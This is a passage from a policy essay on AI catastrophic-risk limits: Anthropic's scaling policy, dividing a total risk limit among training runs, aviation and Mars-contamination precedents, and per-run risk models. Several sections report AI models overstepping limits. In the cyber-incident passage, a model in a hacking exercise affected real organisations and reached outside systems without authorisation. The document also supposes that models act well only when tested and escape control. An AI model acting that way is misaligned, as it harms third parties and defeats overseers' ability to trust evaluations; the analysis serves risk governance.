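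Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, quote Anthropic's earlier description of its safety policy as a promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". That implied a limit on absolute risk, though not a numerical one, and a pause if the company could not meet it. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this language.

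Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help a well-funded team develop a new kind of biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to the most likely routes to such a weapon. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, in which every developer makes a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, even by stealing the model. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard if other developers do not.

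The policy's reasoning is that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. If one pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. The policy concedes that this has not happened yet. Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons: tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, and one company might be unable to build the strongest security without government help.

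The current policy limits this reasoning somewhat. Anthropic must acknowledge in its risk reports when a model poses a significant absolute risk, however little it adds to the risk rivals already pose. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate top-level research and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

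Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They say that under the old policy the company began with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them, whereas now it begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. They accept that the competitive problem is real, and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they also argue that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. Amodei's legislative proposals in November partly address this.

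Marginal risk can understate the danger to the public when every company uses it. Suppose five companies offer models that could each help a terrorist group carry out the same attack. The chance of a catastrophe is 1% if at least one of the models is available and zero if none are. Withdrawing any one model would not change the risk, because the group could use one of the other four. Each company can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero while the public faces a risk of 1%.

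The baseline can also rise gradually. If each new model is allowed to add 10% to the prevailing risk, ten successive models could multiply it by 1.1^10, or about 2.6, even though no single increase looks large.

Marginal reasoning is also weaker for some dangers than for others. A terrorist gains little from a fifth model with the same abilities as the first four, but a fifth model that might escape its developer's control is a new source of danger, which the existence of the other four does not justify.

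A company that cannot bind its rivals may have to consider marginal risk. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports Russell's belief that the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. A regulator can bind every developer in its territory, so it should set its limit on absolute risk. But it faces a similar problem with developers abroad. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. That possibility affects how much good a national limit would do, and may lead a government to exceed it. The government should then admit that it is accepting a risk it considers intolerable, instead of redefining the risk as small.

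### Who may decide

Bostrom's surgical patient can refuse the operation, but nobody has asked the eight billion people who would share the risk from a frontier model whether they accept it. Bove reports that Russell told AFP that governments which let private companies play Russian roulette with everyone are guilty of "a total dereliction of duty". In a separate interview, NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence.

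Surveys provide limited guidance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked 2,778 researchers about the chance that advanced AI leads to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. This is the risk researchers expect, not the risk they would tolerate. A researcher could put the chance at 5% and still consider anything above 1 in a million unacceptable.

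Public polling comes closer to the right question. In an October 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed or should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. Respondents who wanted proof may not have considered what they would give up while waiting for it, and "proven safe" does not correspond to a probability. A better survey would describe the benefits as well as the harm and have people choose between specific risks, though most people find it hard to distinguish 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million.

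Requiring every person's consent would not work either, because one objector could stop any dam or reactor. Societies instead let elected governments impose some risks, which works tolerably well when most of the people in danger are voters. But the American government answers to about 340 million people, roughly 4% of those whom human extinction would kill. An international agreement on the limit would be more legitimate, although most signatories would have little AI industry to regulate and would mainly be deciding how much risk to accept from other countries.

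Some people would reject setting a tolerable risk at all, because they think no one may impose any risk of extinction on others. This view has force, since extinction leaves nobody to compensate and would take everything from people who never agreed to the risk. But zero is unworkable as a numerical limit. No evidence could show that a training run has no chance of contributing to extinction, so a limit of zero amounts to a ban on frontier training. Defenders of the limit can accept a ban, which would at least be clear, but they would also have to address risks that AI might reduce, such as a natural pandemic, or explain why a danger that people create is so much worse than one they fail to prevent. A more moderate position leaves the number open but doesn't let developers choose their own. It holds that no company may impose such a risk for its own profit, and that a government may permit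 it only through a public decision with stated reasons.

### Where 1 in 1,000 falls

In the running example, the tolerable risk is a 1 in 1,000 chance over ten years of a disaster that kills at least a million people. The other figures are for extinction or the destruction of the Earth.

| Basis | Tolerated chance |
|---|---|
| Russell's yearly limits, over ten years | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
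| Compton, as Buck reported | 3 in a million, once |
| Longer lives for 4 generations in 1,000 | 1 in 500, once |
| Jones, 10% growth, middle row | 4.9%, once |
| Bostrom, now or never | 97%, once |

To compare them, suppose that 1 in 100 (an invented fraction) of the disasters covered by the limit would kill everyone. The total limit then allows a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction over the decade. This limit is 100 to 1,000 times looser than Russell's limits and about three times looser than Compton's reported figure, but about 5,000 times stricter than the break-even point in Jones's model.

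A 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction over ten years gives each person about a 1 in a million chance of dying from it each year. British regulators usually stop pressing for improvements below that level. If the other 99 in 100 disasters each killed a million people, they would add only about 1% to each person's risk. But the limit of 1 in 1,000 for all such disasters is 10,000 times looser than the British standard for large accidents, extended to a million deaths. Whether the limit is tolerable therefore depends less on the danger to each individual than on how much worse it is for so many people to die together and for there to be no future generations.

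## Dividing a total limit among many runs

A developer planning a single training run cannot apply a total risk limit of 1 in 1,000 until the regulator has worked out that run's share of it. The share depends on how many runs there will be and whether they could fail for the same reason.

### When runs are independent

Two runs are independent if a disaster in one makes a disaster in the other neither more nor less likely. If each of *n* independent runs has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, the chance that all of them are safe is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

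1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 200 runs over the decade at a 1% risk each, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

In the running example, the government wants the total for 200 runs to be 1 in 1,000. An equal split allows each run

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^(1/200) ≈ 5 × 10^-6,

or 1 in 200,000. Dividing 1 in 1,000 by 200 gives almost exactly the same answer, because small risks nearly add up. Simple addition also errs on the safe side. Whether or not runs are independent, the chance of at least one disaster can never be greater than the sum of the runs' separate chances.

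The forum post *On extinction risk over time and AI* uses this kind of arithmetic to argue that a society willing to risk extinction "time and time again" will almost certainly go extinct, so it should refuse the next risk. One commenter replied that success with advanced AI might create a safe world in which nobody needs to take such risks again. The post's conclusion also depends on the risk not falling quickly. If the first run carries a 1% risk and each later run carries half the risk of the one before, the total stays below 2% however many runs there are. But nobody has shown that the risk of training runs falls like this, and it could rise as models become more capable.

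### When runs share a weakness

Now suppose that all 200 runs rely on the same safety method, which has a 2% chance of being unsound. If it is unsound, it leads to disaster in half of the runs that use it, and if it is sound, none of them end in disaster. Each run taken alone still carries a risk of 2% × 1/2 = 1%. But there is a 98% chance that every run is safe, so the total risk is only

0.02 × (1 − 0.5^200) ≈ 2%.

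The danger is concentrated in the case where the method is unsound. In that case, about 100 runs would end in disaster if developers kept going. Averaged over the sound and unsound cases, the number of disasters is two, the same as for independent runs. In practice, developers would probably stop after the first disaster if they survived it and understood the cause.

A shared method also means that each safe run is evidence about the next one. An unsound method would get through five runs safely only once in 32 attempts. After five safe runs, the probability that the method is unsound falls to

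(0.02 × 0.5^5) / (0.02 × 0.5^5 + 0.98) ≈ 0.06%.

The sixth run then carries a risk of about 0.03%, roughly a thirtieth of the risk of the first.

However, developers can get this evidence only by taking the risk. Half of the 2% total falls on the first run, and 97% falls on the first five. A regulator should therefore be most demanding when developers first rely on a new method, which is also when the least evidence is available.

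The calculation assumes that the sixth run resembles the first five. Greater capability breaks that assumption, so five safe runs with weaker models may provide little evidence about a stronger one. If the method depends on people checking the model's work, it may fail once they can't follow that work. A more capable model might also recognise when people are testing it and behave well only then.

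Suppose that models pass through ten levels of ability during the decade, with 20 runs at each level, and that the method has an independent 2% chance of being unsound at each new level. The total risk is then about 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%. If every run reached a new level, the total would return to 87%.

| What the 200 runs have in common | Risk of each run alone | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| One method, equally sound at every level of ability | 1% | 2% |
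| One method, which could fail at any of ten levels | 1% | 18% |
| Nothing | 1% | 87% |

Safe runs also provide much less evidence about a method when disasters are rare. Suppose the method has a 2% chance of being unsound, but an unsound method causes a disaster in only 1 in 4,000 runs. Each run then has a 1 in 200,000 chance of disaster, exactly the limit in the running example. After 200 safe runs, the probability that the method is unsound has fallen only from 2% to 1.9%. This evidence is also delayed, because the running example counts harm for up to six years after a run begins. With 20 runs a year, about 120 would start before anyone could declare the first one safe.

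A figure for each run therefore leaves out most of what determines the total: how many runs there will be, which weaknesses they share and whether later models will expose new ones. It also hides errors that the runs' estimates share. If all 200 developers use the same method and it underestimates risk tenfold, the true total is about 1 in 100, and approving each run separately would not reveal the mistake.

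### Aviation's one in a billion

Aircraft regulators have been dividing total risk limits since the 1960s. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for catastrophic failures to the supersonic airliner Concorde. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight-hours. It estimated that roughly 10% of these accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, which left one per 10 million flight-hours for all systems together.

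Analysing every hazard to confirm that the combined probability stayed below that figure proved "onerous and somewhat impractical". The authority instead assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The figure of 100 conditions was an assumption. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended total risk. The limit also divides risk among the conditions in one aircraft, not among flights, so the number of accidents it permits doubles when airlines fly twice as many hours.

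These rough assumptions have been good enough because airlines fly so much that a serious error in them would show up in the accident record. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because safety in service has been acceptable, and it says they are not goals for the accident rate. An AI regulator that guessed the number of runs would have no such record to check its guess against.

The FAA doesn't rely on the number alone either. It forbids designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, and it doesn't accept a calculation as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Manufacturers must also look for events that could disable several supposedly independent systems at once, such as a fire, a burst tyre or a maintenance error. Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 flights will fail together once in a million flights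 if they are independent, but as often as once in 1,000 if they share a flaw. Shared weaknesses among the safeguards of one run therefore make a disaster more likely, whereas shared weaknesses among separate runs reduce the chance of at least one disaster but make several more likely.

### Sharing out the risk of contaminating Mars

Planetary protection is a closer precedent, because it divided one total among separate projects over many years. It aims to stop spacecraft from carrying live microbes to other planets, where they could ruin the search for native life. *When Biospheres Collide*, a NASA history (Meltzer, 2011), reports that NASA ordered the sterilisation of any spacecraft that might hit another world in 1959, but soon found that killing every microbe was prohibitively difficult. Participants at a 1962 conference adopted a goal of no more than 1 in 10,000 landings carrying a live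 microbe, which one researcher had estimated was the best that available sterilisation could achieve.

Like the launch limits of today, this was a limit for each mission. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, set a similar one in 1964. In 1969 it agreed on a total: the probability that missions would contaminate a planet during the period of biological exploration should be no more than 1 in 1,000. (The match with the running example is a coincidence.)

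To divide that total, planners needed to know how many missions there would be. The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) cites a 1965 forecast of 60 landers and 30 other missions, and a 1967 forecast of 64 flights. With 64 flights, equal shares would have been 1 in 64,000 each. COSPAR first divided the total among countries. The United States and the Soviet Union each received 4.4 in 10,000, and all other countries together received 1.2 in 10,000. A NASA official then divided the American share among missions, taking account of each mission's type and how many similar missions NASA expected to fly.

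The shares changed over time. NASA's two Viking missions to Mars first received 0.72 in 10,000 each, or 1.44 in 10,000 together. Meltzer recounts that NASA raised the combined share to 2 in 10,000 after earlier Mariner missions to the planet succeeded.

Returning a run's risk allowance because the run ended safely can defeat a total limit. If the AI regulator let each run use the entire 1 in 1,000, then returned the allowance after a safe outcome, 200 successive runs would carry a total risk of 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. A safe outcome doesn't cancel the risk already taken. Stanford Research Institute's *A New Methodology to Integrate Planetary Quarantine Requirements into Mission Planning* (1975), a study for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, rejected this kind of reallocation. A regulator can fairly return an allowance if a developer cancels a run, or if better evidence shows that the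 run was less risky from the start.

Checking a mission against its share was harder than setting the share. Analysts multiplied the number of microbes on the spacecraft by the fraction that would survive sterilisation, then by the probabilities that a microbe would survive the journey, reach the surface, escape from the spacecraft and grow. They had some data for most of these steps but little scientific basis for the probability of growth. From 1964 to 1978, estimates of that probability varied by as much as a factor of 10 billion.

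Such uncertainty makes a share almost meaningless. A spacecraft with a share of 1 in 10,000 could release an average of only 0.0001 microbes if every microbe that escaped would grow, but a million if only one in 10 billion would. In 1978, an expert committee recommended the one-in-10-billion figure for much of Mars, but said it did so "reluctantly", because NASA's procedure needed a number.

By 1981 researchers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory wanted to drop the probabilities. In *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection*, Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues (1981) objected that the inputs were uncertain and that each mission's share depended on predictions of future missions. They also complained that officials had added requirements case by case, so every new project had to negotiate its own figures and would often seek a waiver. The danger seemed smaller by then, because spacecraft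 had found no sign of life on other planets and estimates of growth had fallen so far that the existing rules no longer required any precautions for the outer planets.

COSPAR replaced the total with mission categories in 1984. A mission's category depends on its type and the scientific interest of its target. Under the original proposal, a mission to a planet of no biological interest had no requirements, one to Jupiter needed only paperwork, and a Mars lander needed clean-room assembly, a count of its microbes and possibly partial sterilisation. These rules resemble capability thresholds for AI because an observable feature of the project triggers set precautions, and nobody has to calculate the project's share of a total limit.

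Categories did not remove the need to judge probability. The National Research Council points out that anyone who accepts a certain level of cleanliness and wants contamination to stay unlikely is implicitly making an assumption about the chance of growth. Some missions still had to submit a contamination analysis covering many of the old variables. NASA's experience is discouraging for a per-run limit, because its engineers could count microbes and test their survival, and one unknown step still undermined the result. It is also a reason to keep a total limit, because under categories alone no one has to notice when the number of missions doubles.

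### Launches and falling satellites

American launch rules limit the risk of each flight but set no yearly total. An operator may launch only if the expected, or average, number of public casualties is no more than 1 in 10,000, according to eCFR's *Safety criteria*, the online text of the federal rule as of August 2026. No member of the public may face a risk above 1 in a million from the launch.

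Since 2016 the FAA has set separate "risk budgets" for launch and re-entry, and has required operators to combine the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast into one figure for each launch. It does not add up the risks of all the launches in a year.

Satellites falling back to Earth show how large the uncounted total can become. The FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023), a report to Congress, estimated the expected number of people killed or injured on the ground by falling space objects at 0.072 for 2021. It assumed that 12 proposed constellations, networks of up to thousands of satellites, would be fully in orbit by 2035. If debris from SpaceX's Starlink satellites survived re-entry, the figure would then rise to about 0.6 a year, or about one casualty every two years.

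The limit for an individual satellite was 1 in 10,000. Six thousand satellites a year, all exactly at that limit, would produce the same 0.6 casualties without any of them exceeding it. Spread over eight billion people, 0.6 casualties a year is a risk of about 1 in 13 billion for each person, so the increase would not exceed a limit on individual risk either.

SpaceX disputed the estimate and asked for a correction (Wattles, 2023, *SpaceX fires back at FAA report*, CNN). The company had reported that its satellites burn up completely. The FAA accepts that if this is true, the rise in risk is minimal, since Starlink accounts for more than 85% of the expected risk in 2035. The dispute shows how many projects can share a weakness. Satellites of the same design will either all burn up or all leave debris, so one mistaken assumption would make thousands of separate safety calculations wrong.

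Regulators have been slow to cap the combined risk. In 2023 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, assessed each one separately. When it asked for comments on a cumulative limit, companies with large constellations preferred separate assessment, while other commenters preferred the cumulative limit. The FCC overhauled its licensing rules in July 2026, so the details may have changed. The FAA proposed requiring operators to remove used rocket stages from orbit in a controlled way or move them out of the way, but it withdrew the proposal in January 2026, according to SatNews (2026). AI developers that plan many training runs would have the same reason as companies with large constellations to prefer a separate limit for each run.

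### Five ways to divide the total

The FAA's report lists questions about how to apply a yearly total limit for satellites. Should operators use it up first come, first served, or split it equally? Should the regulator use a rolling average? Does a satellite count in the year it launches or the year it is likely to fall? An AI regulator would face similar questions.

If one point is a one in a million chance of disaster, the total limit in the running example is 1,000 points. Equal shares give each of the 200 runs 5 points. This is simple and hard to manipulate, but it wastes points. A routine run may need only a tenth of a point, while a run that could bring a major medical advance may need at least 20.

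Dividing by capability would let the regulator give more points to runs that advance the frontier. If 20 such runs received 30 points each, the other 180 would share 400, or about 2.2 each. This allocates points according to where the risk probably lies, as NASA did when it divided its share by type of mission. But it gives the biggest allowances to the most dangerous projects, and developers would have a reason to exaggerate what their models will be able to do. Giving the most capable runs fewer points would reverse that incentive but would also block some of the most useful runs.

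In an auction, developers bid for points and can then trade them. Suppose one developer can cut its run's risk by 4 points for $10 million, while another would need to spend $200 million to do the same. If the first makes the cut and sells its 4 points to the second for $50 million, both gain and the total stays the same. Markets in pollution permits work this way, but a training run's risk can't be measured directly as emissions can, so the cheapest way to free up points may be to hire an analyst who gives lower risk estimates. Rich companies could also buy points just to keep rivals out.

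The Stanford Research Institute study proposed something closer to a price. Planners would assign a penalty to contaminating a planet and weigh it against the scientific value of each mission. If an AI regulator valued a life at $10 million, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion. Each point would then cost $10 million, and the developer of a 5-point run would pay $50 million. Developers would have a reason to make any risk reduction that costs less than $10 million per point. But a fixed price doesn't cap the total risk, because a company that expects to earn billions from a run may be willing to pay $1 billion for 100 points.

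Under a first-come, first-served rule, the regulator deducts each run's estimated risk from the total limit and stops issuing permits when nothing is left. The regulator doesn't need to forecast how many runs there will be. Twenty early runs at 50 points each would use up the decade's allowance. This is the worst rule for safety because it rewards developers for starting before their safeguards are ready.

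The last option is a ceiling that the regulator revises every year. The ceiling starts at 100 points, and each January the regulator divides what is left of the decade's 1,000 points by the number of years left. If 30 runs apply under a ceiling of 100, each can have 3.3 points. If developers use only 60 points in the first year, the second year's ceiling is 940/9, or about 104. The regulator may revise the yearly ceiling but must not change the total. If it gave in to pressure and raised the ceiling by 10% every year, the decade's total would reach about 1,600 points.

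| Rule | New entrants | More runs than expected | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Same share as established companies | Total rises, or later shares shrink | Regulator must reserve shares by guessing how many runs they will carry out |
| By capability | Small share until they catch up | Total rises if more runs reach the top class | Capability is hard to check before release |
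| Auction or trade | Must buy points, perhaps from a rival | Total holds and the price rises | Pay nothing unless they join the market |
| First come, first served | Shut out once the points run out | Total holds but permits run out early | Can continue after domestic runs stop |
| Yearly ceiling | Can apply each year | Shares shrink that year and the total holds | Regulator can deduct their estimated risk each year |

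The total limit holds only if the regulator counts every run and the estimates are right. A yearly ceiling divided equally among that year's applicants looks the most workable, because it still works if the forecast is wrong and doesn't encourage developers to race for the whole decade's allowance. Its main drawback is that a developer planning a run three years ahead would not know its share, and a late applicant might find that others had already used that year's allowance.

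None of these rules deals properly with shared weaknesses unless the regulator assesses methods as well as runs. It could set aside 500 points for failures that would affect many runs and divide the other 500 among individual runs, at 2.5 each. It would then assess a widely used safety method once, instead of relying on 200 separate applications. The method with a 2% chance of being unsound would need about 20,000 points, because an unsound method would almost certainly lead to disaster over 200 runs. That is 20 times the total limit, so the regulator would have to reject the method however it divided the points.

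### Runs beyond the regulator's reach

A domestic limit cannot cap the risk from runs abroad. If foreign developers carry out 100 runs during the decade at 50 points each, they add 5,000 points, five times the total in the running example, and no division of the domestic allowance can compensate. COSPAR could reserve shares for other countries because it was an international body. A national regulator can only deduct foreign risk from its own total, which in this case would leave nothing for domestic developers.

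*Planetary Contamination II*, a 1967 article, made the opposite proposal. It argued that no American precautions could bring the risk of contaminating Mars or Venus below the level that Soviet missions had already created, so the United States should limit its contribution to a fixed fraction of the Soviet one. This would avoid expensive precautions that had little effect, but the American allowance would grow whenever the Soviet Union became more careless. Similarly, if a government allowed its AI developers a fifth of the foreign risk, and the foreign total rose from 5,000 points to 10,000, the domestic allowance would double from 1,000 to 2,000.

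The argument is also weaker for AI than it was for Mars. Once microbes have spread across a planet, a second contaminated spacecraft does little further damage, but a second AI disaster that kills a million people is as bad as the first. Extinction is the only harm that can happen just once, and a domestic run still adds to the chance that it happens.

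## Estimating the risk of one run

If the tolerable risk is split equally among runs, each run in the example may carry a risk of at most 1 in 200,000. Analysts can't use accident records to check whether a run meets that limit, because no training run has caused a disaster on this scale. They can instead build a risk model by breaking the path from the AI model's abilities to the harm into steps and estimating the probability of each step.

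### A chain of four steps

The analyst first lists the pathways by which the run could lead to a million deaths, and any overlooked pathway is in effect given a probability of zero. For a frontier model, the list would include a biological attack planned with the model's help, a cyberattack on essential services, theft of the weights, and harm by a model acting on its own.

In February 2026, Anthropic made an omission of this kind in its first Risk Report, a public assessment of the dangers of its own models. The report did not consider the platforms where contractors converse with the models to provide feedback. For eleven months, the filters meant to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on those platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic found no clearly concerning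 misuse in the conversations its staff later read, but in August it raised its estimate of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

The analyst then splits each pathway into steps. The table does this for the biological attack, with invented probabilities.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above it | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model can give serious help with a weapon | 0.2 | Tests of earlier models, trials with novices |
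| Safeguards would not keep that help from a malicious group | 0.05 | Attacks by hired testers, past failures |
| A group uses the help to carry out an attack | 0.02 | A short history of attempts |
| The attack kills at least a million people | 0.01 | Simulations of epidemics |

Multiplying them gives

0.2 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2 × 10^-6,

or 1 in 500,000, which is two fifths of the run's allowance.

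Each probability must assume that the earlier steps have happened. The 0.05 for safeguards, for instance, is the chance that they fail when the model is capable enough to be dangerous. An analyst who took the figure from tests on a weaker model could be badly wrong. If safeguards on the more capable model fail a quarter of the time, the risk from this pathway is 1 in 100,000, twice the limit for the whole run.

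Most of the reduction in the estimate comes from the two steps with the least evidence. Capability and safeguards, which have more evidence behind them, together reduce it by a factor of 100. The other two steps reduce it by a factor of 5,000, but they depend on how many groups would try such an attack and how far it would spread, and there is little data on either. A second analyst who put each of those two steps at 0.1 would get 1 in 10,000 for the same pathway, which is fifty times higher, and no existing evidence would clearly refute that estimate.

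### What trials and incidents contribute

Leading models already beat experts on written questions about laboratory procedures, but that knowledge may be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this in a laboratory by randomly assigning 153 novices to work with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of those with AI help completed a core set of tasks, against about 7% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pooling the results of individual tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

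In the risk model, this trial is relevant only to the 0.2 estimate for dangerous capability. An analyst who had started at 0.3 might lower the estimate to 0.2 after reading it, which would cut the pathway's risk by a third. A bigger reduction would be hard to justify, because so few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a doubling in the chance of finishing them. The trial also tested mid-2025 models on novices, so it is weak evidence about how much a late-2026 model could help a group that includes a trained biologist.

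Evidence about safeguards has a different weakness, which is that testing a filter doesn't reveal whether some traffic bypasses it. Hired testers can measure how often they get past a filter, but Anthropic's filters failed because they were not running on part of its traffic. Suppose a determined group has a 2% chance of beating the filter, and there is a 10% chance that an unfiltered route exists, which the group would find half the time. The chance of failure is then about 7%, and most of it comes from a route the testers never examined. After discovering the gap in its own filtering, Anthropic concluded that other, similar problems were more likely.

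Incidents provide real data for the pathway in which a model acts on its own, but turning them into a rate requires a denominator. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise inside a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 attempts, or about 1 in 5. Anthropic's own records give much lower rates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts in which its models might have reached the internet during hacking tests. The search found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems, or about 1 in 47,000. The company later found a fourth case and widened the search to 481 million transcripts,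 which revealed no others of similar severity, giving a rate of about 1 in 120 million.

The highest of these rates is about 25 million times the lowest, though each is correct for the transcripts it describes. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off, while many of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do harm. An analyst has to decide which setting most resembles the coming run. For reinforcement learning with software tools, the rate of 1 in 47,000 seems a better starting point than either extreme, though a more capable model could do more harm. None of these incidents killed anyone, so they provide no data on the last step of the chain.

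### Asking experts for the missing numbers

When there isn't enough data, analysts can question experts in a structured way, as the nuclear industry does. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) is one of the most detailed public attempts to do this for AI. It contains nine risk models, each for a different kind of cyberattack.

For each attack, the researchers first estimated a baseline without help from AI: how many attackers there are, how often each one strikes, how often an attack succeeds and how much damage a successful attack does. Experts then judged how these numbers would change if attackers had a model that reached a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, two collections of hacking tests. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges to produce a range of possible total damage.

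Such a model multiplies its factors together, so modest increases in several of them can greatly increase the estimated damage. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 groups each make five attacks a year, 10% of attacks succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The yearly damage is $20 million. If AI raises the number of groups to 25, the attacks by each to eight and the success rate to 15%, the damage triples to $60 million, although no single factor rose by more than 60%. In the published models, AI likewise increased harm in several ways at once, by making attacks more effective and extending them to more targets.

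The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that the researchers questioned the experts using a protocol called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert studies the evidence alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the extremes. Giving the extremes first makes people less overconfident. The experts then compare answers and revise their own in private, and the analysts combine the results.

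The researchers also ran the procedure with language models simulating the experts, partly because real experts tire and are hard to assemble. This makes it possible to estimate hundreds of numbers. But ten simulated experts that run on the same model may all share its mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people.

For a regulator, the most useful feature of this work is that it links test scores to risk. A developer could run the tests at any point in training and look up the matching risk estimate. The method carries over only partly to the running example, for two reasons. Its baseline comes from experience, because cyberattacks happen every day, but attacks that kill a million people have no comparable baseline. Also, once a model has solved nearly every test in a collection, its score stops rising even if the danger continues to grow. The Next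 Web reports that Anthropic's models have already reached this point on the company's clearest measures of their ability.

### Adding the pathways and stating the spread

In the running example, suppose that analysts put the biological pathway at 2 in a million, theft of the weights at 1, a model acting on its own at 1, and a cyberattack at 0.5. The sum is 4.5 in a million. The limit is 5 in a million, so the run passes. (An attack with a stolen model counts only under theft, or it would appear twice.)

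That total uses best guesses. Suppose the analysts are 90% sure that each of the four numbers in the biological pathway is within a factor of three of the truth. If their errors are unrelated, some will cancel out, and the 90% range for the pathway runs from about 1 in 4.5 million to about 1 in 56,000. If one optimistic panel supplied all four numbers, they may all be too low. If each is three times too low, the pathway's true risk is about 1 in 6,000.

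The spread matters even to a regulator who wants a single figure, because high possible values raise the average risk more than low ones reduce it. If a risk is equally likely to be 1 in a million or 9 in a million, the overall chance of disaster is the average, 5 in a million. If the errors are independent, of the size given above, and equally likely to be too high or too low by any given factor, the biological pathway has a best guess of 2 in a million but an average of 4.9 in a million. If the other pathways are equally uncertain, the run's total risk is about 11 in a million, more than twice the limit.

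The same run therefore meets the limit when its risk is calculated from best guesses but exceeds it when calculated from averages. The average should be compared with the limit, because a limit on the probability of disaster has to account for the possibility that the analysts are wrong. Using the average also means that admitting uncertainty uses up part of a developer's risk allowance, which gives the developer a reason to gather better evidence but also to overstate its confidence.

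### Forecasting a model that does not exist yet

Nobody can test a model before its training run starts, so at that stage the 0.2 for dangerous capability is a forecast, usually based on how earlier models improved as developers added computation and better methods.

Such forecasts work better for general ability than for the particular skills that make a model dangerous. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the company's index of general capability. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the August 2026 edition of the company's report, equates that gain with about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the index score would probably have been surprised by the research score.

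Even a finished model's abilities can be hard to measure. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR (2026) could not use these tests alone to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend.

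The estimate therefore needs updating at checkpoints, which are points during training when the developer saves the weights and tests the unfinished model. Suppose that if the dangerous capability is going to appear, a test halfway through has a 70% chance of showing warning signs, and that if it isn't, there is a 10% chance of a false alarm. After a clean test, the chance that the capability will appear falls from 20% to

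(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 8%.

It rises to about 64% after a warning. The table applies these figures to the biological pathway, using best guesses and keeping the other three steps unchanged.

| Stage | Chance of dangerous capability | Risk from this pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 20% | 2 in a million |
| Halfway, clean test | 8% | 0.8 in a million |
| Halfway, warning signs | 64% | 6.4 in a million |
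| Finished model has the capability | 100% | 10 in a million |

A run can therefore start well within its allowance and exceed it halfway through, even if nobody made a mistake. The forecast of 2 in a million already included a one-in-five chance of ending in the bottom row.

A clean test result may not hold for later checkpoints. Models gain much of their practical skill during reinforcement learning, so a test at the end of pre-training may come too early to detect it. The developer should test again before each new stage of training, before staff start using the model, and before release.

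### Ratings in words

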